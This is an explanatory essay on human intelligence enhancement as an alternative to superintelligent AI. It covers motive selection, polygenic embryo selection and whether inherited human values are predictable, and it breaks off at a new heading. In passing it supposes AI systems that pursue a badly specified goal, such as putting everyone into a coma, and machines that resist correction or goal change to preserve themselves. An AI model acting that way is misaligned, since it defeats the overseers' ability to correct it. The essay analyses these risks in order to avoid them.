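# Human enhancement as an alternative to artificial superintelligence, and the problem of what to enhance

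## The proposal and the problem it is meant to solve

Human intelligence amplification is any method that makes living or future people substantially better at solving hard cognitive problems. The methods range from choosing among embryos by their genes, which is close to current fertility medicine, to running a copy of a human brain on a computer, which is far from anything that exists. Several writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) recommend amplification for safety reasons. They expect someone to try to build a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive task, and they doubt that anyone knows how to give such a machine the right goals. They argue that smarter people would supply much of the intelligence without the unfamiliar motives a machine might have.

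The main objection is that enhancement is also a kind of optimisation. Whoever enhances people has to decide what to enhance, and a bad choice can cause harm, as it can when optimising machines.

### Alignment and goal specification

An agent is aligned when its aims agree with what its makers, or humanity at large, have good reason to want. Alignment is separate from ability. In an early chapter on AI risk, Yudkowsky (2006) called confusing the two the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. His example is the argument that a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, so the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes. The conclusion doesn't follow unless the superintelligence would also want to bake them.

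Giving a machine the right goals requires goal specification, which means stating what an optimisation process should aim at, precisely enough that meeting the stated goal achieves what its makers intended. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, describes a case where this goes wrong. Suppose a robot's makers forbid it to let any human come to harm through its inaction. People come to harm all the time, so a sufficiently powerful robot might decide that the safest course is to put everyone into an artificial coma. This would fully meet the stated goal, but nobody would have the safe and active life the makers had in mind.

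The makers could add a clause about comas or define harm more carefully. Danaher doubts that this would help much, because the new wording would have gaps too, as people who draft laws often find. Humans who follow a rule usually avoid monstrous results because they share intuitions and background beliefs with whoever wrote it, but a machine may have none of these.

Yudkowsky's chapter distinguishes philosophical failure from technical failure. In a philosophical failure, the makers build the wrong thing, so even complete success would help nobody, as with the coma robot. In a technical failure, the machine does not work the way its makers think it does. Current methods leave a lot of room for technical failure. Developers train a large network instead of writing a goal into it line by line, and its motives, whatever they turn out to be, come from the training.

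### Bostrom's four ways of choosing motives

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divides the possible remedies into capability control, which restricts what an AI can do, and motivation selection. The EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* defines the second as trying to influence what the AI wants to do. Bostrom lists four forms of it.

Direct specification means writing the rules, or the ultimate aim, into the machine, and the coma robot shows how this can go wrong. Domesticity means giving the machine a goal so modest that it has no reason to meddle with the wider world, such as answering questions correctly from inside a sealed computer. Such a goal is easier to state than a full set of human values, though the machine and its makers must still agree on what counts as a small impact. Indirect normativity means specifying a procedure for finding the standard rather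 than the standard itself. The machine is to work out what people would have wished if they had thought about the matter long and hard, and then act on that. Danaher worries that a procedure that is only slightly wrong could have devastating results.

Augmentation starts with a mind whose motives are already acceptable, most obviously a human mind, and raises its intelligence until it is superintelligent. Nobody has to design the mind's motives or write down what a decent person wants. A participant in *Superintelligence 14*, part of an online reading group on the book, described this as using motives that one believes to be friendly without selecting them.

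Augmentation can't be used on a newly built AI, which has no earlier motives to keep. It applies only if superintelligence arrives by another route, such as biological enhancement, brain emulation or brain–computer interfaces. Danaher notes that the choice may therefore be forced, because whether augmentation is available depends on which technology produces superintelligence first. Bostrom also thought it hard to guarantee that such a large change would leave human motives uncorrupted.

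### Three versions of the proposal

People who recommend "making humans smarter instead" may have augmentation in mind, or either of two less radical plans.

One of these is replacement, in which enhanced people do the work for which others would build superintelligent AI. They make the discoveries, cure the diseases and deal with the other threats to civilisation, so nobody needs to build the machine. In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, an early survey of the field, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2013) report a suggestion that cognitive enhancement could turn incomprehensible mysteries into tractable problems. Replacement works only for as long as nobody builds the machine anyway. Yudkowsky's chapter dismisses as implausible a future in which humans continue indefinitely and no mind ever exceeds the present upper bound on intelligence. If he is right, replacement gives people more time, and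 its value depends on how they use it.

The other plan is for enhanced people to work out how to build superintelligent AI safely before anyone builds it. Benson-Tilsen (2024), in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, argues for this because humans alive now cannot solve the philosophical problems involved within the few decades available. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares also argue for it in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their case depends on the ability to tell knowing how to do something from feeling close to doing it. Alchemists lacked this ability when they tried to make gold, and Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers are in much the same position with alignment. They suggest that researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might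 learn to notice their own rationalising, until the plans they expect to work do work.

The three plans require very different amounts of enhancement. Augmentation requires someone to keep their mental integrity while becoming a mind millions of times larger. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that preparation does not require this. Replacement could stop at any level, though stopping at a modest one would mean giving up much of what people hope to get from superintelligent machines. An argument that supports one plan may therefore not support another. Good evidence that people made slightly cleverer keep an ordinary conscience would greatly strengthen the case for preparation but barely change the case for augmentation.

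### The methods

Six methods come up repeatedly. Two rely on polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants.

| Method | What it changes | In whom |
|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | No DNA; prospective parents implant the embryo with the best polygenic score | A future child |
| Repeated selection over cell generations | The genome of a line of cells, through several rounds of reshuffling and scoring in the laboratory | A future child who grows from the final cell |
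| Germline editing | Chosen stretches of DNA in an egg, sperm or embryo | A future child and that child's descendants |
| Gene editing in adults | Chosen stretches of DNA in existing brain cells | A living adult, without effect on descendants |
| Brain implants | Connections, as electrodes link parts of one brain to each other, to a second brain or to a computer | A living adult |
| Whole brain emulation | First the medium, as software reproduces a scanned brain, and then the software itself | A digital copy of a particular person |

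Benson-Tilsen divides the methods on such lists into two kinds, a distinction that matters for both safety and feasibility. Some methods copy what nature has already produced. Billions of people differ in intelligence, and researchers can find the genetic variants associated with those differences without understanding how any of them affects the brain. Other methods require people to work out for themselves what makes a mind better. Emulation is one of these, because a faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original until someone finds an improvement.

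Genetic methods that work on embryos, or on the cells that precede them, are slow because the child has to grow up, and they raise a moral problem because the child cannot consent. Methods for adults avoid both problems. Benson-Tilsen nevertheless puts most of his hope in germline engineering, his term for making a child from a cell with many intelligence-raising variants, whether by editing or by selection. He rejects caffeine, sleep, brain training and mnemonic systems as alternatives, since they may help but do not raise the upper limit on intelligence.

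### How the idea developed

Yudkowsky was sceptical at first. In a chapter drafted in 2006 and published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), he considered a deliberately extreme case in which scientists scan a person's brain neuron by neuron and upgrade the copy until it is superintelligent. He thought this could not plausibly happen before someone built an AI. He argued that a computer able to simulate a brain in every relevant detail would have far more power than an AI needs. He also argued that nobody could improve the copy without understanding in detail how brains produce intelligence, and that by then they could probably build an AI directly.

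In the chapter's closing pages, Yudkowsky compared the problem to flight. He predicted that building a Boeing 747 from scratch, though hard, would prove easier than scaling up a living bird to that size "or graft[ing] on jet engines", so the sensible order is to build the airliner first. The comparison has force against emulation and any radical redesign of the brain. It has much less against embryo selection, which chooses among existing embryos without redesigning them.

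The chapter made separate arguments about milder enhancement. It said that drugs such as caffeine or piracetam will not make anyone much smarter than Einstein, and that until enhancement can do that, it might be more effective to spend the same effort finding an extremely clever living person and putting them to work. It argued that stronger methods would come too late, because regulators might refuse the experiments and even geniuses take years to learn their art. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be pleasantly surprised if augmented humans built a safe AI before anyone else built an unsafe one, but he was not willing to delay his own work on AI in the hope that they would.

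In their survey's section on enhancement, Sotala and Yampolskiy found two motives for it in the literature, keeping pace with machines and improving humanity's general ability to solve problems. They noted that people who are better at solving problems are also better at inventing dangerous technologies. For that reason, some writers would combine enhancement with moral enhancement, which is meant to improve people's motives or moral judgement. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought emulation seemed the most promising enhancement proposal, since researchers could record and alter any part of an emulated brain without surgery. As a rival to the bird comparison, they suggested that someone who knows no architecture but needs a sturdy house may do better to copy an existing one than to design a new one.

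Bostrom's 2014 book treated enhancement as one of several ways to reach superintelligence. According to *SRG 4*, the reading group's notes on the relevant chapter, he expected both biological enhancement and emulation to succeed after enough incremental progress, but thought the path to AI was less clear and possibly discontinuous.

By 2024, when Benson-Tilsen published his overview, the emphasis had moved to genetics. His target is many people with cognitive ability seven standard deviations above the mean, a level that a normal distribution would produce about once in 10<sup>12</sup> people, which is more than have ever lived. He would go no higher, because every further change to the process that makes humans adds risk. His view of emulation is nearly the opposite of Sotala and Yampolskiy's. An emulated mind would be free of the limits of a skull and open to alteration, which he considers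 dangerous because partial success at emulation could give AI developers a major advance and complete success could produce a human-like mind with distorted values.

In 2025, Yudkowsky endorsed the idea he had once set aside. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* presents human enhancement as one of several paths worth heavy investment and as the one that "holds the most promise", while conceding that success is very uncertain. His position has changed less than the endorsement suggests. He still wants people beyond Einstein's level, and he still thinks enhancement would lose a race against AI. But the 2006 draft held that "mere fallible humans" could succeed in building a friendly AI, whereas the supplement says humanity is nowhere close to solving the problem. The draft also treated giving up a technology as close to impossible, since everyone would have to comply. The supplement makes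 a halt to frontier AI development the first step, so that enhancement would not have to race AI.

He also changed what he compared enhancement with. In 2006 he compared the untidy human brain with an AI that engineers would design from the start with stability in mind. The supplement compares it with AI systems that companies grow by training and do not understand. The brain looks much better in this second comparison because the alternative is worse.

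### Where a goal still has to be specified

Enhancement promises a way around the work of writing down human values. The objection is that the work returns in three places.

The same problem arises in choosing a trait to enhance. Benson-Tilsen wants more creativity, wisdom, taste and judgement, as well as cleverness. Geneticists cannot score an embryo for wisdom, so the measure available to them is IQ, which he calls a very imperfect proxy, though measurable and sufficient for the purpose. Selection then acts on the proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what one really wants.

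The problem of what to enhance arises again with character. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a project to create enhanced researchers could be kept honest as long as the people in it "start out visibly altruistic and charitable", gain intelligence slowly and work in a well-designed institution. Someone has to define altruism and decide how to recognise it in a candidate or, harder still, in an embryo. Danaher suggests that augmenting Florence Nightingale to superintelligence might be wonderful, while augmenting Hitler might be a nightmare.

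The problem of specifying a goal returns with any AI that the enhanced people build, since it will need a goal like any other AI. Under preparation, they are meant to build one. Replacement avoids the problem for as long as nobody does. Under augmentation, the enhanced mind's own aims take the place of a written goal, so people specify the goal by choosing whom to augment.

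## How far biology could raise human intelligence

Benson-Tilsen's target of seven standard deviations above the mean is 105 points above the mean of 100 on the usual IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points. Embryo screening can now offer parents a few points. Both figures rest on the same kind of genetic prediction, and much of the dispute over how far biology could raise intelligence is about what would happen if someone used it to seek much larger gains than anyone has yet tried.

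### Predicting intelligence from DNA

To make a polygenic score, geneticists collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people. They look at many places where people commonly differ by one letter of DNA, and estimate for each place how much higher or lower carriers of one version score on average. Almost all of these estimates are tiny. To score someone new, they count how many copies of each variant the person carries (none, one or two), multiply each count by the variant's estimated effect, and add up the results.

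They then test the score on people who were not in the original study. The usual measure is R², the share of variance in the trait that the score explains, which is the square of the correlation between the two. An R² of 12% means a correlation of about 0.35. Guessing that everyone has an IQ of 100 gives errors with a standard deviation of 15 points, and using each person's score would reduce this only to about 14.

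Polygenic scores for intelligence have improved quickly. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues put the best score at about 5% of the variance, against roughly 25% for height. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) cites one above 12%. Aporia's *A new polygenic score for intelligence* reports about 18% for a score from the company Herasight. That last figure deserves some caution, because Aporia is a magazine that favours enhancement and the score is a commercial product.

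Embryos from the same parents are siblings, though, and a score that works between strangers works less well between siblings. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by the group behind the 2019 study, explains that a score works partly by predicting a person's ancestry, or the parents' genes and so the kind of home they make. Suppose a variant has no effect on the brain but is common in families that read to their children. The score will give it some weight, which helps predict which of two strangers does better on a test, but not which of two brothers does, because they grew up in the same family.

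In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev therefore looks at estimates from families. He gives 4.9% for the intelligence score in use at the time, and 14% as the most that any score of this type could reach, no matter how many people geneticists recruit.

Herasight's 18% is above Gusev's ceiling of 14%, and noise in the tests may explain part of the gap. A short test measures ability badly, so genes appear to explain less of ability than they do. For one such test, Aporia reports that correcting for this raises the share that common variants could explain from 23% to 38%. If the tests behind Gusev's estimate were equally noisy, the same correction would raise his ceiling to about 23%. An 18% score would then be possible, but it would already be most of the way to the limit.

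### Choosing the best of several embryos

Siblings also differ less than strangers do, which leaves less to choose from. A child's polygenic score is the average of the parents' scores plus a random deviation from the shuffling of genes when eggs and sperm form. If people pair up at random, the average of two parents' scores has half the variance of a single person's score. The population's variance stays about the same from one generation to the next, so the shuffling must supply the other half. The IQ predictions for a set of siblings therefore have a standard deviation of 15 × √(R²/2) points.

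Now suppose a couple has n embryos and implants the one with the highest score. Statisticians know how far the largest of n draws from a normal distribution lies above the mean, on average. Call it m<sub>n</sub>, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. This gives

expected gain = m<sub>n</sub> × 15 × √(R²/2).

With ten embryos and an R² of 12%, the predictions have a standard deviation of 3.67 points, and the expected gain is 1.54 × 3.67, or about 5.7 points. But the 12% comes from comparing unrelated people. With Gusev's 4.9%, the gain falls to 3.6 points, and with his upper limit of 14%, it is 6.1. He adds that when a person takes an IQ test twice, 30 days apart, the two scores differ by 8 points on average.

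In this formula, the gain grows with the square root of R², so doubling the gain requires a score that explains four times as much variance. Adding embryos helps even less, because it takes a hundredfold increase, from ten to a thousand, to roughly double the gain, and no woman produces a thousand eggs in a treatment cycle.

Karavani and colleagues tested this by simulation. They randomly paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men 500 times and used the normal rules of inheritance to generate ten imaginary children for each pair. They then picked the child with the highest genetic score, using a score with an R² of 4.3%. The median gain was 3.0 IQ points, and gains for individual couples ranged from about 1 to 7. With five embryos, the typical yield of an IVF cycle, the average gain was about 2.5 points. These results are reasonably close to the formula's predictions of 3.4 points for ten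 embryos and 2.6 for five.

The simulation gives only a predicted gain, because simulated children have no real test scores to compare it with. The group checked its method against real adults by using height in 28 large families, some with as many as 20 children. Carmi Lab reports that the child with the highest score for height was the tallest as an adult in only a quarter of the families. Nobody has yet done an equivalent check for intelligence in children selected as embryos.

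Parents would also face a wide range of outcomes. Karavani and colleagues considered a generous case, in which the score explains 15% of the variance and the parents' IQs supply all the remaining genetic information. Average parents who chose the highest-scoring of ten embryos could expect a child with an IQ of about 106, with a 95% range from 88 to 125. The child would have about a one in four chance of an IQ below 100.

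Parents often can't use their first-choice embryo, because some embryos turn out to be abnormal, some do not survive freezing, and others fail to implant or end in miscarriage. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen calculated that selecting from ten embryos with a 2016 polygenic score should yield about 3 IQ points before counting these losses. When he included the losses from two real groups of IVF patients, the estimated gain was 0.39 points for one group and 0.68 for the other.

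These numbers are far below the ones that made embryo selection famous among people who write about superintelligence. *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) gives gains of 4.2 points for choosing the better of two embryos, 11.5 for the best of ten, 18.8 for the best of a hundred and 24.3 for the best of a thousand. It uses the same arithmetic as above but assumes that the predictions for siblings vary with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which corresponds to a score with an R² of 50%. Branwen thought that common variants could explain about 33% of the variance in current test results, or 44% with better tests, so the paper assumes somewhat more predictive power than even a perfect score of the present type would have. Its figures are best read as an upper limit on what selection could do, while the 2019 simulation estimates what was possible at the time.

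The following table applies the formula to each of these values of R².

| R² | Where the value comes from | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | Score used by Karavani and colleagues | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| 4.9% | Score current when Gusev wrote | 2.7 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| 12% | Score cited by Benson-Tilsen, between strangers | 4.3 | 5.7 | 9.2 |
| 14% | Gusev's ceiling | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
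| 18% | Herasight's score, according to Aporia | 5.2 | 6.9 | 11.3 |
| 50% | Implied by Shulman and Bostrom's table | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Even in the most optimistic row, a typical IVF patient's child gains less than 9 IQ points. Selecting once among sibling embryos will not produce the researchers that Benson-Tilsen or Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

### The case for fifty points

Shulman and Bostrom judged that embryo selection alone would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years, but that it could have very large ones if combined with eggs and sperm grown from stem cells. This combination is called iterated embryo selection, and Shulman first described it in 2009, according to the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, take stem cells from them, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and start again.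 Several generations would take less time than one child takes to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom's 2014 table estimates that ten rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would add less than 130 IQ points, allowing for diminishing returns.

Benson-Tilsen prefers a variant that creates an embryo only at the end. Meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, shuffles genes. If researchers learned to trigger it in cells that keep growing in a dish, they could repeatedly shuffle the genes, score the resulting cells and select the best. He estimates, very roughly, that this could raise the polygenic score by more than ten standard deviations for about $100,000 and a few months' work.

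When a score rises by one standard deviation, the trait is expected to rise by a fraction of a standard deviation equal to the correlation between them. An R² of 12% means a correlation a little above 1/3. So he calculates that ten standard deviations of selection on the score should raise IQ by more than 3.3 standard deviations, or about 50 points.

A gain of 50 points would give a child of average parents an expected IQ of 150, which about one person in 2,000 already has. The child's genetic score would be far rarer, because a normal distribution produces a score ten standard deviations above the mean only about once in 10<sup>23</sup> people. An IQ of 150 is still less than halfway from the average to Benson-Tilsen's target of seven standard deviations above it. Such children would differ in IQ almost as much as other people do, because the score doesn't capture everything that affects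 IQ, and perhaps one in 20,000 would reach the target by luck. To bring the average such child there, a laboratory would need about 21 standard deviations of selection with the same score, a more predictive score, or exceptional parents.

The gain also depends on R². Selecting cells in a laboratory captures only the direct effects of genes on the child, so variants that merely correlate with a certain kind of family add nothing. If the right value is Gusev's 4.9%, the correlation is 0.22 and the same ten standard deviations give 33 IQ points. His upper limit of 14% would give 56.

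Gusev also describes an odd result from a large British dataset. Young and colleagues separated the estimated effect of genetic variants on the people who carry them from the association between the same variants in parents and their children's results. For cognitive ability, the two had a correlation of about −0.59, so variants that went with higher ability in children who carried them tended to go with lower ability when only the parent did. Gusev thinks this pattern shows that the studies contain some source of error that nobody has yet identified. Such an error would make little difference to a couple choosing among five embryos, but ten standard deviations of selection could magnify it.

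The calculation also assumes that effects add up, so that a variant that adds a tenth of a point in an ordinary genome adds the same amount in one that already has thousands of similar variants. The best evidence for this comes from animal breeding. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay by the co-founder of a gene-editing company, claims that breeders have raised the weight of chickens by about 40 standard deviations over their wild ancestors. Breeders achieved most of this change without new mutations, by bringing together in one bird variants that were already scattered through the population. This should have been impossible if effects stopped adding up just beyond the natural range.

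The comparison is encouraging, but chicken breeders could see whether each generation thrived before choosing the next parents, so combinations that didn't work dropped out along the way. Selection in a dish would go through all its generations with no living person to examine. The essay concedes this and advises staying mostly within the natural human range for the first generation.

How well the effects of genetic variants keep adding up far beyond the normal range of intelligence probably depends on what the variants do. Some may simply do damage, and removing more of them should keep helping until none are left. Others may set a quantity, such as brain size or energy use, that can go too high. Geneticists mostly don't know which variants are which. They also couldn't easily measure the result, since test-makers calibrate IQ tests on ordinary people and no test can distinguish an IQ of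 190 from one of 205.

All this depends on producing a healthy child, which Benson-Tilsen considers the main bottleneck. DNA carries chemical marks that help determine which genes are active in which cells. Eggs and sperm have their own pattern of marks, and an embryo needs the right pattern to develop. Cells that have spent months in a dish don't have it. Researchers don't fully understand what the right pattern is or how to restore it, and a mistake could harm a child in ways that no polygenic score would reveal.

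Editing would avoid the rounds of selection, and *How to Make Superbabies* claims that 500 edits could add about 50 points, while choosing among 500 embryos would add only 12. But as Branwen points out, editing requires knowing which variants cause the differences, and most of these are still unknown. Selection doesn't require this knowledge, because neighbouring stretches of DNA usually pass from parent to child together. A score can therefore use a variant with no effect as a marker for an active one next to it. Choosing an embryo with the marker usually brings the active variant too, whereas editing only the marker would achieve nothing.

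### Why evolution has not already done it

Even if the genetics works as hoped, it is puzzling that humans would need genetic enhancement. Greater intelligence would seem useful to almost any human who ever lived, so if a few changes to DNA could supply it without drawbacks, natural selection should have spread them long ago.

Algernon's law, as writers on enhancement call it, is named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose artificially raised intelligence does not last. In Benson-Tilsen's version, the law is that any change to the brain that evolution could have made but didn't is at best neutral for reproductive success. A change that makes people cleverer must then either have a disadvantage or be one that evolution could not have made.

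In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg developed the same thought into a test for particular proposals. In an updated version, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) ask why, if a supposed enhancement would be beneficial, humans have not already evolved that way. They think a good proposal should answer this question, and that a proposal without an answer probably has a hidden drawback.

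Evolution may have limited brain growth because of constraints that no longer apply. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and 60% in newborns. Our ancestors often went hungry, so a brain that needed more energy could have killed them. A larger head at birth could also have killed the mother. People in rich countries now have plenty of food and access to caesarean sections. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest that slightly more brain growth before birth, or slightly longer growth in infancy, might be feasible today.

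Another answer is that evolution couldn't produce the improvement. It proceeds by small steps and can't plan, so it gets stuck wherever every small step makes things worse. The appendix may be an example. People might be better off without one, but a smaller appendix becomes inflamed more easily, so natural selection has no gradual way to remove it. Evolution can also be very slow. Bostrom and colleagues cite a calculation that a recessive mutation raising reproductive success by 0.1% would need 9,200 generations to spread from about one person in 10,000 to half the population. At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years.

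Some changes that people would want may also have failed to evolve because natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. Many people who use contraception consider it an obvious improvement, even though it reduces the number of descendants they leave. A change that made someone a far better mathematician but slightly less fertile would have died out, though plenty of people might still choose it.

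Benson-Tilsen's most relevant answer for selection on polygenic scores is that it could remove harmful mutations that natural selection has not. New mutations arise in every generation, and natural selection removes them only as fast as their carriers leave fewer children, so a population always carries some slightly damaging variants. Choosing among thousands of cells can apply much stronger selection than nature ever did and remove more of them. If these variants account for most of the genetic variation in intelligence, Algernon's law is not much of an obstacle. But he allows that evolution may at some point have selected against further intelligence, in which case some of the variants that a laboratory would remove are there because they did something useful.

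The challenge is weaker within the existing human range. People with an IQ of 150 exist, and many of them live long and healthy lives, so any harm their genes do must be bearable. Nobody has ever scored ten standard deviations above the mean, so there is no similar evidence for that level. Bostrom and colleagues are cautious even about some much milder interventions, such as stimulants that reduce the need for sleep, because sleep has functions that scientists don't yet understand.

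### What clinics and laboratories can do now

Companies already sell parents intelligence scores for their embryos. According to *How to Make Superbabies*, Heliospect offered couples a ranking of their embryos and said that choosing by it would add 3 to 7 IQ points. That gain fits the formula if the couple has several good embryos and the score still predicts differences between siblings. Herasight sells a competing score. No trial has confirmed either company's claims by testing the children once they grew up, and none could for many years. *Foretelling the Future*, a review of genetic testing in embryos, describes polygenic screening as still experimental, with most of the data coming from models. Fertility clinics don't offer it as standard care, and professional societies have warned that it is not ready, according to the scoping review *Ethical and social implications of implementing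 polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*.

Ancestry also limits who could benefit. The Carmi Lab notes that the scores for height and IQ work considerably worse outside European populations, because they do not transfer well to people unlike those in the original studies. Parents who screen for several traits at once will gain less on each, and a high score for intelligence may come with a higher risk of some other problem.

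Any larger gains depend on stem-cell research. The EA Forum's entry identifies the difficulty of making eggs and sperm from stem cells as the main obstacle to iterated selection. Branwen put the method more than ten years away, said it might not be feasible for decades, and noted that the research has no clear cost curve or trend to forecast from. *How to Make Superbabies* is more hopeful. It emphasizes a paper that Sergiy Velychko and colleagues published in *Cell Stem Cell* in December 2023. They reported that changing a single amino acid in one of the proteins used to make stem cells gives cells with much greater developmental potential. If that holds in primates, a laboratory could make hundreds of edits in a cell, check each one, and then grow an embryo from it. It is far from certain that this will hold, and the argument comes from someone whose company would profit.

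Without such cells, an editor has about a day to work on a newly fertilised egg, and the essay puts the limit at perhaps five edits. That might be worthwhile against some diseases, where a handful of variants have large effects, but by the essay's figures an edit for intelligence adds a tenth of a point on average. Visscher and colleagues modelled heritable polygenic editing in *Nature* in 2025 and also focused on common diseases, not intelligence. Carmi and other critics replied in the same journal that editing embryos against disease was still unsafe and unproven.

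Benson-Tilsen optimistically estimates that editing adults' brains could raise intelligence by at most two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. The editing tools are hard to deliver into the brain, would miss many cells, and damage some of the DNA they touch. Many of the relevant genes are active only in childhood, so even a perfect edit would come too late to have its full effect.

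The law varies by country and by method. Parents in the United States may legally screen embryos for complex traits, as Carmi Lab noted in 2019. That year, Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies* reported that British law allowed screening only to prevent serious disease, and that some other countries had no specific rules. Heritable editing meets much more resistance. China imprisoned He Jiankui for producing the first children from edited embryos in 2018. The US Congress has attached a clause to the Food and Drug Administration's yearly budget that bars the agency from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

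## Whether inherited human values are more predictable than trained ones

Suppose a laboratory can produce healthy people far cleverer than anyone alive today. Anyone who prefers them to a similarly capable machine on safety grounds has to be more confident about what they would want than about what the machine would want. Advocates of enhancement think this confidence is reasonable because these people would still be human.

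### Three grounds for predicting an agent's aims

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and defines intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A very intelligent machine could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on Boracay, and Bostrom thinks a machine with a goal like that would be easier to build than one with human values.

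Bostrom offers three grounds for predicting what an agent will want. The first is design. If an agent's makers can give it a goal that it will stably pursue, anyone who knows what the makers want can predict the agent's aims before it exists. The second is inheritance. An agent copied from a human, such as a brain emulation, might have that person's motives and might keep some of them after an upgrade to superintelligence. The third is that most agents share some instrumental aims, which are useful for achieving other aims. An agent with almost any long-term goal has reason to stay in existence and to stop others from changing the goal, because it is more likely to achieve the goal if it still exists and still pursues it.

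Bostrom's doubts about augmentation apply to inherited values too. He warned that uploading a brain, or merely running the copy afterwards, could also corrupt the person's goals.

Developers of trained networks can't predict a network's goals well from its design, because they don't write the goals in. They can still predict its instrumental aims, which are those that would serve almost any goal. These aims are worrying because they suggest that a capable machine would resist correction whatever it wanted. But a person seven standard deviations above the mean in intelligence would have the same reasons to protect herself and her plans. If enhanced people are safer than machines, it must be because of what they inherit.

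Bostrom was discussing digital copies of people, and genetic enhancement differs from that case in two ways. First, it involves no upload that could go wrong. Second, an emulation copies an adult whose character friends and colleagues already know, whereas an embryo has a new, random mix of its parents' genes, so any prediction about its character has to start from what people in general are like.

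### The premises of the argument

The argument from inheritance needs four premises:

1. Human beings share a set of basic motives that evolution gave them.
2. Raising someone's intelligence leaves these motives in place.
3. Anyone who has these motives will behave in ways that other people can broadly predict.
4. The behaviour they predict is good enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in their If Anyone Builds It supplement that humans come "pre-aligned" in a way that AIs don't. They observe that the smartest humans have the same basic prosocial motives as everyone else. A modestly enhanced person would still have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as other people. They see a far larger gap between people and any AI, even one whose training makes it sound human.

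They accept that enhanced people on a team building superintelligence might act selfishly or even try to seize power. But they consider this problem tractable, unlike the problem of machines whose motives nobody understands.

The claim that motives stay in place applies only to modest enhancement, and it is hard to test without enhanced people. Evidence about ordinary people bears more directly on the other three premises.

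### Why human minds might share one design

In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), Yudkowsky argues from genetics that people must have nearly the same mental machinery. If a mechanism in the brain needs six genes, and 10% of the population carries each one, the chance of having all six is 0.1<sup>6</sup>, or one in a million. Even a person who had all six would pass on only about half of them to each child. Natural selection can hardly favour a combination of genes that occurs so rarely.

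Natural selection can build a complex mechanism one gene at a time. Gene A spreads because it is useful alone. Once nearly everyone has A, a gene B that works only alongside A becomes useful and spreads too. By the time a mechanism has dozens of parts, every member of the species has it, except where a mutation has broken it. Yudkowsky allows one exception, for differences between the sexes. Otherwise individuals differ only in the details, as birds of one species may have smoother or rougher feathers but all have wings. He also cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of traits that appear in every known culture, such as telling stories, making promises and feeling sexual jealousy.

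If he is right, selecting among embryos or cells is unlikely to create a new kind of motive, because it only produces new combinations of genetic variants that people already carry. Breeders have made chickens 40 standard deviations heavier, but the birds still have the organs of their wild ancestors.

Commenters on the essay raised some good objections. Natural selection can preserve a trait that is beneficial only when rare. Cheating, for example, may succeed among honest people but fail among other cheats, so a population could go on containing both types. The genetic argument is also too strict, since gene B can spread when only a fifth of the population carries gene A, provided that B doesn't harm the rest. One commenter added that if an attitude were contrary to human nature, no human could hold it. Human nature in this sense includes everything anyone has ever wanted, so appealing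 to it doesn't narrow the prediction much.

Bostrom describes human minds as a small cluster in the space of possible minds, where the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. The cluster does seem small when human minds are compared with a machine that counts sand, but it includes both of Danaher's candidates for augmentation, Florence Nightingale and Hitler. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argue in *On Universality and Uniqueness* that evolution explains both the differences between people and what they share.

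In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) look for common motives further back in evolution. They informally divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural change. For the mammalian part they rely on Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who identified seven emotional systems that all mammals have: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. These systems depend mainly on old structures beneath the cortex, which vary less among mammals than the cortex does.

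Sarma and Hay wanted to give an AI a reasonable first guess about human values, which it would improve by observing people. They did not propose to enhance anyone. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), which Sarma co-wrote, acknowledged major controversies in the underlying science.

Even if the science is correct, the seven systems don't support very detailed predictions, since rats have all of them too. A system for care leads a mother to look after her young, but it doesn't settle whether she will care about strangers or people not yet born. Sarma and Hay accept that mammalian values differ from human values and that much of what people now value is a product of history.

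They hope that many human conflicts are shallower than they look. If one friend wants Indian food and the other Italian, the first may just want spice and the second noodles, so a Thai restaurant would satisfy both. But shared motives can also cause conflict, as when two people fight because they both want to be in charge.

### Predictable motives can be bad ones

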